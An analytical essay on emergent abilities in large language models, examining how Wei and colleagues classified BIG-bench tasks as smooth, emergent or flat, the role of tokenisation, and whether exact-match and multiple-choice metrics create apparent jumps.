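Relatively small shares of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, which suggests that procedures were not the main source of jumps. This surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic. The five keywords with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word applies), truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which types of task are most emergent.

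The low share for arithmetic partly reflects how Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks. Their smooth list contains five variants of "simple arithmetic", which probably all carry the arithmetic keyword. They put BIG-bench's main arithmetic task under "other" because it fitted none of their categories, so it doesn't count as emergent, even though they note that it emerges at 1 billion parameters. Merging the five variants and counting the main task as emergent would raise the share for arithmetic.

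The other shares are uncertain too, because most keywords have fewer than twenty tasks. In a group of ten, relabelling one task changes the share by ten percentage points. The groups also overlap, since a task can have several keywords. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that analogy tasks are especially likely to improve abruptly, but it counts against any simple rule that procedural tasks improve abruptly while knowledge tasks don't.

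Tasks with the keyword "multi-step" often had flat curves, as did tasks with keywords for computer code and visual reasoning (8 of 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat). This is compatible with the view in the BIG-bench paper if those tasks jump at a larger scale, but the curves end at PaLM, so they can't confirm that. The analysis also doesn't test the paper's claim about brittle metrics, because the keywords describe what tasks are about, not how they are scored.

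MMLU, which is not part of BIG-bench, raises another difficulty. It is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, many of which rely on knowledge. Wei and colleagues found that models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. When they compared models with 7 billion parameters to the largest ones in two other families, scores improved most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, although the latter exams presumably involve more calculation.

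### Hidden spelling

A rival explanation for the tasks with letters and digits is how text is prepared for a model. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, often several characters long, and replaces each with a number. "Apple" might be one token and "plepa" three, and nothing in their numbers shows that the two strings contain the same letters. A tokeniser might also keep 538 whole but split 1131 into 113 and 1, so that the digits don't line up in columns.

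On this account, unscrambling and arithmetic are fairly simple once a model knows which characters its tokens contain, and scores jump when it has learned this for enough tokens. This can be tested, because models that receive single characters or digits should then improve more smoothly and succeed at much smaller sizes.

Experiments on spelling support the part about size. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) compares models that read ordinary tokens with ByT5, which reads the individual bytes that computers use to store characters. Among the token-based models, only PaLM came close to perfect spelling. Its largest version spelled over 99 percent of English words correctly when given 20 examples in the prompt. Even the smaller versions of ByT5 reached at least the mid-90s. The experiment didn't test unscrambling, so it doesn't show whether reading bytes would also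 smooth out the jump on that task.

Token-based models learn some spelling without being taught to spell. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, examined the embeddings of two earlier language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. The embeddings held enough information to spell up to a third of each model's vocabulary correctly.

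Gradual learning of this kind could still produce a sudden rise in unscrambling accuracy. Suppose a jumbled word splits into three tokens and the model must be able to spell all three. If the three are independent, a model that can spell a third of all tokens can spell all three in about 4 percent of such words, and a model that can spell 90 percent of tokens can do so in about 73 percent. This example is simplified, because jumbled words tend to break into short tokens that may be easier to spell.

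A model may also need a good deal of internal processing to work out how a word is spelled. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) trained small classifiers to predict a word's next character from the activity in each layer of a model. Character information was not readily available just after the embeddings, and accuracy rose sharply at a later layer. This rise was between layers of one model, so it is only indirect evidence about jumps between models of different sizes. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, the larger of two Llama 3 models did better at unscrambling, but larger models still made errors related to tokenisation.

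The 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. One possible reason, which Wei and colleagues mention, is that PaLM splits numbers into single digits. But none of the 14 tasks is mainly about arithmetic, so they don't directly test whether this helps. They include interpreting metaphors, guessing films from emojis and reading comprehension, and better training data is a more likely reason for the better results on most of them.

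PaLM also can't show whether splitting numbers into digits makes arithmetic improve smoothly, because its smallest model used 3.7 × 10²² training FLOPs, already more than GPT-3 had used when its arithmetic improved abruptly. A test would need smaller models that differ only in how they split numbers.

Other results count against the explanation. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes five tasks in which models had to recover distorted words. Performance generally improved smoothly with size, even though the models read tokens rather than individual letters. The largest model solved 40.2 percent of the easier anagrams and 38.6 percent of the words whose letters had been cycled, as in "remo" for "more". Hidden spelling therefore doesn't always produce a jump. None of the models could recover words spelled backwards, although reversal is just one way of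 scrambling a word. Knowing the letters was evidently not enough, unless the anagrams were easier because some of their letters stayed in place.

The result for cycled letters also differs from BIG-bench's. Wei and colleagues list BIG-bench's version of the task as flat, with no model better than random. Differences in the prompts or word choice may explain this, and could also affect the curve for unscrambling.

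*CharBench* (2025), a test of counting and locating letters in words, finds that the tokenisation properties it examines play no significant role in how well models do. This weakens the claim that models make errors on a particular word because of how it splits into tokens. A model trained on single characters might still do better on all words.

Changing the input of an existing model has helped only slightly. *See the Text* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on words shown as images instead of text tokens. Accuracy on 3,200 unscrambling items rose by 0.93 percentage points, and the best model in the study reached only 12.5 percent. However, the 3-billion-parameter model had already finished training, so it had no chance to learn language from images of words.

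Even if hidden spelling explains the jumps in unscrambling and arithmetic, it does little to explain the jump in figure-of-speech detection. A model can recognise "as stubborn as a mule" as a simile without knowing how the words are spelled. Most tasks on analogies, social situations and emotions don't require knowledge of spelling either, and Wei and colleagues found some of the highest shares of emergent tasks in these areas.

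## What share of the tasks rose smoothly, jumped or stayed flat?

Wei and colleagues classified about 28 percent of BIG-bench tasks as improving smoothly with scale, 32 percent as jumping and 21 percent as staying at the level of guessing. The remaining 19 percent fitted none of these descriptions. Other estimates of the share that jumped range from about 5 to about 25 percent. Most of the disagreement comes from how a jump is defined, which models are included and which tasks are counted in the total.

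### What the lists contain

Wei and colleagues gave each task one label and listed the tasks by name under each label. They give few totals, so the numbers and percentages below come from counting the names.

| Shape of the curve | Tasks | Share of 210 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28% | Date understanding, unit conversion |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% | Sports understanding, word sorting |
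| Emergent only with PaLM | 42 | 20% | Guessing films from emojis, logic grid puzzles |
| Flat | 45 | 21% | Sudoku, program synthesis |
| Other | 40 | 19% | Boolean expressions, movie recommendation |

The 42 PaLM tasks are those on which every GPT-3 and LaMDA model scored near random. With the 25 above them, they make 67 emergent tasks, slightly more than the number that improved smoothly. Quanta Magazine's statement that performance rose smoothly on "most tasks" therefore doesn't match these lists, where smooth tasks are a minority even among the tasks that improved.

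The 40 tasks under "other" are a mixed group:

| Reason | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Better than random, but unrelated to scale | 27 |
| Worse with scale | 5 |
| Too few examples | 3 |
| Incomplete results | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 2 |

The 27 tasks in the top row also have curves with no upward trend, but their scores are above the random baseline. If "flat" meant only that bigger models do no better, it would cover 72 tasks, or 34 percent of the benchmark. At least three of the five tasks that got worse measure social bias, so a worse score on those means more biased answers rather than lost skill. One of the two miscellaneous tasks is the main arithmetic task, and the other is a text-generation task whose scores were negative for reasons Wei and colleagues could not explain.

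Some closely related tasks fell into different categories. The bias test "bbq lite" got worse with scale, while "bbq lite json", apparently another version of it, improved smoothly. The task on common misconceptions is emergent, but its Russian counterpart is flat. Of four tasks on proverbs, the one that pairs Swedish with German is smooth, the one that pairs Swahili with English emerged with LaMDA, and the other two emerged with PaLM. A label therefore applies to a particular set of questions in a particular format and language, not to a general skill such as understanding proverbs.

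### How firm the labels are

The two co-authors who sorted the tasks by eye had to agree before labelling a task emergent, but not before giving it any other label. This may have lowered the emergent count, since disputed tasks went into other categories. Wei and colleagues don't report how often the two disagreed, or how they handled tasks that rose steadily in one model family and abruptly in another.

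The border between smooth and emergent is especially hard to draw. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Wei and colleagues' short definition (absent in small models, present in larger ones) leaves out suddenness. A task whose score climbed evenly from chance to 90 percent would satisfy it. For the BIG-bench lists, Wei and colleagues added that the rise must not be smooth, but the two people looking at the curves decided how steep it had to be. Their choices matter because the totals are close. If they had called ten of the 67 emergent tasks smooth, smooth tasks would have outnumbered emergent ones, 32 percent to 27 percent.

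The emergent label also covers very different levels of skill. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), the largest PaLM model, given five solved examples in the prompt, scored 97.7 percent on a commonsense task called crass_ai and 7.6 percent on a task with physics questions. Both tasks are on Wei and colleagues' list of those that emerged with PaLM. A score of 7.6 percent can be well above random if a model has to write out its answers, but few people would say that such a model can do physics.

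Small tasks are another source of doubt. Wei and colleagues set aside three tasks for having too few examples, yet they counted one on logical arguments as emergent, though it has only 32 examples and they acknowledge that this may add noise. On 32 questions with four options each, the score of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If all 24 models in the three families guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 40 percent, 15 points above the baseline. There is a one-in-eight chance that this model would be the largest in its family, which would make the curve look like a late jump. Luck can't explain the many emergent tasks with more questions, but it could affect the smallest ones.

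The later paper *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* selected 21 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM's performance was roughly level at 8 and 62 billion parameters and then rose at 540 billion, or which remained hard even for the largest model. Wei and colleagues classify 19 of these tasks as emergent with PaLM. This overlap isn't an independent check of their classification, because their work inspired the selection criterion.

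### Why other figures are lower

Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports breakthroughs on about 5 percent of 204 tasks, or roughly ten. It describes them as "rapid, dramatic jumps in performance at some threshold scale" but gives no numerical rule for identifying them. Wei and colleagues classified more than six times as many tasks as emergent.

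A different choice of models could explain much of this gap, because only 25 tasks, or 12 percent, are emergent without PaLM. But one of the article's examples of a jump, detecting offensive content in Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), rose only with PaLM on Wei and colleagues' lists. If this example is among the 5 percent, the figure includes PaLM, and the rule for a breakthrough must have been much stricter than Wei and colleagues' rule for emergence. A task that rises from chance to 15 points above it could be emergent without being a dramatic jump.

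The same article says that language models can produce "hundreds" of emergent abilities. "Hundreds" doesn't contradict the 5 percent, since it isn't a share of BIG-bench. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 exam subjects from MMLU, 7 tasks from other papers and 12 prompting or training techniques that only help large models.

According to discussions of PaLM, its performance jumped on around 25 percent of BIG-bench tasks. PaLM has only three sizes, so a jump can mean little more than that the score rose much more between one pair of adjacent sizes than between the other. The sizes are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, since the number of parameters increases by a factor of 7.8 in the first step and 8.7 in the second. A natural test is therefore to draw a line through the scores of the two smaller models and check how far above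 it the largest model's score is.

Suppose the three PaLM models score 40, 45 and 70 percent on a task with four options. The line through the first two scores predicts about 50 percent for the largest model, so its actual score is nearly 20 points higher. This counts as a jump with a cut-off of 10 points but not with a cut-off of 20. The task is not emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because the smallest model already scores 15 points above chance.

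This difference may be why the share reported for PaLM, a quarter of tasks, is larger than the corresponding share in Wei and colleagues' classification. They found that only 25 tasks, or 12 percent, first rose above chance with the largest PaLM model. A quarter would be about 38 of 150 tasks or 53 of 210. Smaller models may already have had some success on the additional tasks.

The number of BIG-bench tasks was still changing when Google announced PaLM in April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, put it at "more than 150". They compared PaLM with two other model families on 58 of these tasks and found that its average score rose in line with the logarithm of its size. An average can rise this steadily even if many tasks improve abruptly, because some can jump between 8 and 62 billion parameters and others between 62 and 540 billion. The smooth average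 therefore does not show that most tasks improve smoothly.

### Which tasks to divide by

The 67 emergent tasks make up a third of the benchmark or more than half of it, depending on which tasks are left out of the total.

| Tasks included | Total | Smooth | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 210 | 28% | 32% |
| Smooth, emergent and flat tasks | 170 | 34% | 39% |
| Tasks that clearly improved with scale | 125 | 46% | 54% |

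Of all BIG-bench tasks, 32 percent jumped. The share was 54 percent among tasks on which models improved, which is more relevant to someone who already knows that models have improved on a task and wants to know whether the improvement was sudden. The 54 percent can't be used to forecast a new task, because nobody knows in advance whether models will improve on it.

Duplicate tasks have less effect. Counting the five variants of "simple arithmetic" as one task would lower the smooth total from 58 to 54 and raise the emergent share of improving tasks only from 54 to 55 percent.

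Using a selected part of the benchmark is riskier. Ye and colleagues compared a BIG-G model with 2 billion parameters to GPT-3 Large. In the full results, BIG-G won 14.3 percent of the comparisons and GPT-3 Large won 30.4 percent, with the rest tied. When they tried to recover these results from the BIG-bench Hard tasks alone, BIG-G won 20.1 percent and GPT-3 Large won 9.8 percent. If a hard subset can reverse the ranking of two models, it can also give a misleading share of smooth or abrupt curves, especially since its organisers choose tasks by how badly models do on them.

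The share of tasks counted as emergent can be far higher on a different benchmark. Wei counts 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects as emergent, or 89 percent. Of these, 44 rose above chance with the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The next smaller Chinchilla model has 7 billion parameters, so any subject learned within that tenfold gap appears to jump at 70 billion. All the subjects also use the same multiple-choice format, so they are more likely than BIG-bench's varied tasks to rise above chance at around the same model size.

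### How the largest model changes the count

Wei's list also gives the model with which each of the 67 BIG-bench tasks emerged, so we can calculate what the totals would have been if developers had stopped earlier. The table assumes that the 58 smooth tasks and the 40 others keep their labels.

| Largest models included | Emergent | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B and LaMDA 69B | 2 (1%) | 110 (52%) |
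| GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B | 25 (12%) | 87 (41%) |
| The same, plus PaLM 8B | 28 (13%) | 84 (40%) |
| The same, plus PaLM 62B | 42 (20%) | 70 (33%) |
| The same, plus PaLM 540B | 67 (32%) | 45 (21%) |

The top row is approximate because the sources disagree on two tasks. In Wei's list, phonetic transliteration emerges with GPT-3 175B and word unscrambling with LaMDA 137B, but in the earlier paper both jump with smaller models, at about the same scale as modified arithmetic. The trend doesn't depend on a few tasks, though. Before PaLM, flat tasks outnumbered emergent ones by more than three to one, and afterwards there were more emergent tasks than flat ones.

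Under this classification, the emergent share tends to grow as developers add larger models, even if the way models learn hasn't changed. If all existing models score at chance on a task and a larger one then succeeds, the task counts as emergent because its curve already has a long flat stretch. It can become smooth only if someone trains models of intermediate sizes or a new family with a different curve. A benchmark designed to be too hard for its first models will produce many such cases. In 2022 the best models averaged less than 20 on BIG-bench, on a scale where 100 means very good performance, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024).

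Of the 42 tasks that emerged with PaLM, 17 did not need a larger model. The first models to rise above chance on them were PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B, which have fewer parameters than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models and used less training compute. On 14 of these tasks, PaLM 8B was still near random and PaLM 62B was not, so scale did matter within the PaLM family. On the other three, even the smallest PaLM model succeeded, so PaLM's own curve has no flat stretch before the rise. These three count as emergent only because models from other families had failed at them. Leaving them out would lower the emergent total to 64, or 30 percent, and leaving out all 17 would lower it to 50, or 24 percent.

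For the 25 tasks that emerged with PaLM 540B, the only evidence of a rise is that one model's score. No larger PaLM model exists, so it is unknown whether the scores would have kept rising, levelled off or fallen.

A task may get a different label when tested on a model family outside the classification. Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, among the 27 BIG-bench tasks on which performance is better than random but unrelated to scale. Yet in the main part of their paper they use it as an example of emergence, based on results from Gopher, another DeepMind family. Small Gopher models scored no better than random, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 percentage points above random. The choice of family could explain the different labels, but the two tests may also differ in format.

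### What could happen to the 45 flat tasks

Wei and colleagues describe the flat tasks as candidates for future emergence, and the PaLM results support this. Of the 87 tasks that were flat with GPT-3 and LaMDA, 42 (48 percent) became emergent with PaLM. If the same proportion of the remaining 45 became emergent with a later model family, about 22 more tasks would be emergent, for a total of 89, or 42 percent of the benchmark.

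This is only an illustration, because the remaining tasks are the ones on which even PaLM failed, not a random sample of the original 87. Some of them, such as classifying small images or recognising handwritten digits drawn with keyboard characters, are poorly suited to a model trained on text. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models may never learn tasks that are too unlike their training data.

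A flat curve also doesn't show what a model needs in order to improve. The Word in Context test, which is not part of BIG-bench, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM 540B later scored above chance without such a change, so in this case more scale was enough.

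The opposite happened with "navigate", one of the 45 flat tasks, which asks whether a series of instructions such as "turn right" and "take 6 steps" leads back to the starting point. Guessing gives 50 percent, and PaLM 540B scored 55.3 percent. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, researchers at Google trained PaLM a little further on the same mixture of data, but with a different objective. The model had to fill in missing passages and continue texts, and it could read the given part of a text in both directions. This took less than 0.2 percent additional compute and raised PaLM 540B's score to 67.0 percent. After the same kind of training, even the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the original PaLM 540B.

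The result rules out model size as the only obstacle on "navigate", although someone who had only the original PaLM curve might have concluded that the task needed a model far larger than 540 billion parameters. The researchers think the task became easier because the model could relate earlier and later instructions in both directions, but they didn't test this explanation separately from the other changes in training.

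*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4, a later model, performed about as well as people or better on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-bench Hard. But a good score from a single model shows only that a task has become solvable. We need scores from several sizes of the same model family to tell whether the improvement was smooth or abrupt, and the 2022 lists don't have these for GPT-4.

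## Why do the abrupt cases concentrate in exact-match and multiple-choice scoring?

More than 92 percent of the emergent cases that Schaeffer and colleagues examined on BIG-bench involve two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. They attribute this to the metrics themselves, which can make gradual improvement look late and steep. But BIG-bench also uses these metrics for a large share of its tasks, so many cases would fall under them even if scoring had no effect. The published counts can't fully separate the two explanations.

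### What the 92 percent is a share of

Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if jumps reflect real changes in what models can do, a model family that jumps on a task should do so under every reasonable metric. If the metric produces the jumps, they should cluster under a few metrics, regardless of the task or model family. Schaeffer's team tested this on published scores because, at the time, outside researchers could not query most of the models or see their outputs.

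"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" calculates an emergence score, which BIG-bench calls breakthroughness, for each combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, including exact string match, multiple-choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures word overlap. The paper also examines the cases Wei labeled as emergent by hand. These fell under 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92 percent of them.

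The 92 percent is therefore a share of the cases already labelled emergent, not of all BIG-bench tasks or all exact-match and multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues don't give the number of cases, but Wei lists 67 BIG-bench tasks as emergent, each under one model, and 62 of 67 is 92.5 percent. If those are the right numbers, emergent tasks scored with these two metrics make up about 30 percent of the 210 tasks that Wei and colleagues classified.

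The list gives tasks and models but no metrics, so the count presumably uses each task's preferred metric. The count can't show that a task jumped under one metric and improved smoothly under another, because that requires scoring the same outputs with both metrics.

### Getting every token right

For exact string match, Schaeffer and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. They suppose that the cross-entropy loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, following a power law:

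loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of the correct token is then

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

An exact match on an answer of L tokens requires all of them to be correct. If each is correct independently of the others, the chance of this is

exact match ≈ p^L

They contrast exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. Its expected value is roughly L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give:

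| Chance of one correct token (p) | Exact match | Wrong tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Each change reduces the number of wrong tokens by one.

The BLEU column applies the same reasoning to long texts in which each word is one token. Runs of one, two, three and four words have probabilities p, p², p³ and p⁴ of matching, and the geometric mean of these is p^2.5, so BLEU still bends the curve even though it gives partial credit. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues also show that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, for example from 5 to 10 percent.

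When models from the GPT-3 family multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, their accuracy fell approximately geometrically as the target grew from one digit to five, which is what p^L predicts.

With a power law, however, a longer answer moves the accuracy curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as dividing N by L^(1/|α|). If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, a model needs about 210 times as many parameters to reach a given accuracy on five-token answers as on one-token answers. At that rate, accuracy takes more than four tenfold increases in size to rise from 10 to 90 percent for either length. Answer length can therefore explain why accuracy rises late, but the steepness of the rise depends on how fast the loss falls.

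A smooth law can reproduce the jump in three-digit addition, where accuracy is 1, 8 and 80 percent at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, but the law has to be much steeper. If α is −0.9, the loss falls about eightfold with every tenfold increase in size, and a curve that passes through 8 percent at 13 billion parameters gives 0.6 percent at 6 billion and 78 percent at 175 billion.

The same law fails for smaller models. At 1.3 billion parameters it predicts one correct answer in about 500 million, although a random guess among the roughly 1,800 possible sums would be right far more often. The loss of real models very probably falls slowly at first and then faster as the models grow. This is a rough calculation from three rounded scores, but it suggests that exact match exaggerates an acceleration already present in the probabilities.

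Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but argue that it produces results resembling the published curves. They also assume a constant error rate per token, which they call "empirically false". One step of their derivation replaces the average accuracy with the exponential of the average log accuracy, which is a mathematically loose approximation.

Applying p^L to the average per-token accuracy p can be misleading when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and has a 0.4 chance of getting each token right on the other half. Its average p is 0.7, which gives a predicted exact-match score of 17 percent on five-token answers, but its actual score would be about 51 percent. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes the overall curve rise earlier and more gradually than p^L suggests, so a sharp jump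 on such a task is harder to attribute to the metric.

### Picking the top option

Multiple-choice grade doesn't require a model to get a series of tokens right, so p^L doesn't apply to it. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues report in their 2023 preprint that emergent abilities "appear most commonly on the discontinuous Multiple Choice Grade", so the more detailed part of their explanation doesn't cover the most common kind of abrupt case.

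Multiple-choice tasks can improve abruptly because the metric has a threshold. On a yes-or-no question, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The score on a single question always changes abruptly, but the score on a whole task jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size.

A bias shared by all the models could make accuracy jump abruptly. Suppose "yes" is correct for half the questions and "no" for the other half, and all the models lean towards "yes". On every question where "no" is correct, five models of increasing size give "no" probabilities of 0.30, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.54, rising by 0.06 each time. The first four answer "yes" to everything and score 50 percent. The fifth scores 100 percent if it still gets the other half right.

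A flat stretch is harder to produce without a shared bias. Suppose the probabilities of the correct answers follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Raising them all by 0.02 lifts the score from 50 to about 58 percent. The metric magnifies the improvement, but the score rises as soon as the probabilities do.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues accepted that exact match on long answers could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence, but called this "at best an incomplete explanation" because classification tasks also show emergence. The threshold in multiple-choice grade is a possible answer to this objection. Whether it explains long flat stretches depends on how the models' probabilities are distributed over the questions, which the count of metrics doesn't test.

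Schaeffer and colleagues trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off stayed low and then rose abruptly. This is good evidence that scoring with a threshold can make smooth improvement look abrupt, but it doesn't show how many of BIG-bench's jumps arose this way.

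### What a small test hides

On a test with 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 0.2 percent will usually score zero, just like a model with no ability. The table gives the chance that a model scores zero on five-token answers, again assuming independent tokens.

| Chance per token | True accuracy | 32 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
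| 0.2 | 0.03% | 99% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 93% | 78% | 9% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 36% | 4% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.3 makes an exact match on a five-token answer more than seven times as likely, but models at both levels will probably score zero on a 100-question test. The repeat-copy logic task has only 32 questions, so even a model that gets half its tokens right has a 36 percent chance of scoring zero.

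Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra questions for their two arithmetic tasks and tested four models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. All four scored above chance on both tasks. Even the small models could therefore do some of the arithmetic, though a short test might have suggested they could do none.

A bigger test reveals small differences between weak models, which may help with forecasting, but the late rise remains. Scores of 0.03 and 0.24 percent both look like zero on an ordinary percentage axis, and the improvement is visible only on a logarithmic one. A user would still find all of these models nearly useless for the task.

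*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, reports that only 16 percent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some curves will look abrupt by chance if researchers examine enough of them. They estimate that BIG-bench has about a million combinations of task, metric and model family, based on at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. But those figures multiply to only 88,000, and even that is probably far too high, since most tasks use only a few of the metrics. The warning is still reasonable for tests with few questions, but chance is a much weaker explanation for the 67 tasks on Wei's list, many of which have hundreds of questions or more.

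### How common are these metrics anyway?

Exact match and multiple-choice grade account for 92 percent of emergent cases, which is evidence of a link only if they cover a smaller share of all BIG-bench tasks. If that share were 60 percent, the evidence would be strong. None of the studies discussed here gives the number of tasks for each preferred metric, so we can't make the comparison directly. The table shows what the result would mean for different shares, assuming that 62 of the 67 emergent tasks use the two metrics.

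| Share of the 210 tasks that use the two metrics | Emergent share of those tasks | Emergent share of the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49% | 6% |
| 70% | 42% | 8% |
| 82% | 36% | 14% |
| 93% | 32% | 33% |

The last row is a reason for caution. Of the records Ye and colleagues used, 93 percent were scored by exact match, multiple-choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum. The figure without ROUGE must be lower, but they don't report it. They also counted experiment records rather than tasks, which gives more weight to tasks with many subtasks. The natural_instructions task has 61 subtasks, which could be nearly a fifth of the 313 in their data. They also excluded tasks that run as programs, which may well use most of the unusual metrics.

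The number of metrics suggests that fewer tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grade. If there are 39 preferred metrics and each task has only one, the other 37 must belong to at least 37 tasks. That leaves at most 173 of the 210 tasks, or 82 percent, for these two metrics. At this limit, 36 percent of the tasks with the two metrics would be emergent, compared with 14 percent of the rest. The limit would be higher if some tasks have subtasks with different preferred metrics.

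Even a real difference would not show that the metrics cause the jumps. Many of the other 37 metrics have names such as "gender_bias_score", "fairness" and "targets_reached", and seem to measure social bias or success in a game. A change in a bias score has no obvious equivalent to going from guessing to competence, so bias tasks might rarely count as emergent under any metric. It is also unsurprising that only 4 of the 39 metrics have emergent cases if most metrics are used for only one or two tasks.

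The tasks' keywords allow another kind of rough comparison, because Google's alphabetical list of BIG-bench tasks marks which ones are multiple choice. The table combines Wei and colleagues' labels with the first 130 entries in that list, from "abstract narrative understanding" to "parsinlu reading comprehension".

| Label | Tasks | Marked multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 35 | 20 (57%) |
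| Emergent | 46 | 37 (80%) |
| Flat | 22 | 16 (73%) |
| Other or unlabelled | 27 | 24 (89%) |
| All | 130 | 97 (75%) |

Multiple choice is only slightly more common among emergent tasks than among all tasks. Comparing emergent tasks with smooth ones is more informative because models improved on both. Of the improving tasks marked multiple choice, 65 percent are emergent, compared with 38 percent of the rest. If a task's format were unrelated to whether it was labeled emergent or smooth, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25.

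Tasks with written answers were less often emergent than multiple-choice tasks. This moderately supports a link between multiple choice and abrupt improvement, but it doesn't support the idea that long exact-match answers are the main cause. The keywords describe a task's format, not its preferred metric, so they can't separate exact match from other ways of scoring written answers. A few tasks have keywords for both formats, but counting them as written-answer tasks hardly changes the result.

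The definition of emergence may contribute to the gap. Random guesses score close to zero on a task with written answers, so a small model that gets 3 percent right is already above chance. On a question with four options, a model that knows 3 percent of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 27 percent, which looks like the 25 percent expected from chance. The same gradual learning could therefore count as "smooth" in one format and "emergent" in the other.

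### A hard floor at zero

The emergence score is itself biased towards exact match, because a run of scores at or near zero makes the median step between successive models tiny. Suppose six models get each token right with probability 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the metric is the share of correct tokens, the median step is 10 points and the emergence score is 8.8. On exact match with five tokens, four of the six models score almost exactly zero, so the median step is only 0.03 points and the emergence score is about 1,900.

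This objection applies to the figure of at most 5 out of 39 metrics, but not to the 92 percent figure, because Wei's labels don't use the emergence score. It also can't explain why multiple-choice grade ranks high, since models that guess on multiple-choice questions rarely score zero.

### Does partial credit measure the right thing?

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that people often want an exact match from a model. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs the answer 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit seems unhelpful to him, and any rule for it would be arbitrary.

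If the correct answer is 30, for example, digit-by-digit scoring gives 90 more credit than 29, even though 90 is off by 60 and 29 is off by 1. This is because 90 has one digit right and 29 has none. Word unscrambling raises the same problem, and Wei and colleagues consider exact match the only sensible metric for it.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that switching to a continuous metric doesn't change the fact that a model has gained an ability. A model that used to fail at addition and now succeeds has become useful for addition, however gradually its probabilities changed. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it is compatible with the claim that the same change looks smooth on another scale, because Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether the change is sharp and unpredictable, not whether it is useful. They also concede that the best metric may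 depend on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether people's judgements have a threshold.

Wei agrees that a smoothly improving substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He also rejects the idea that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. When he redrew the arithmetic curve on a linear axis, the steep rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. Developers also tend to increase model size by multiples, which makes a logarithmic axis the natural choice.

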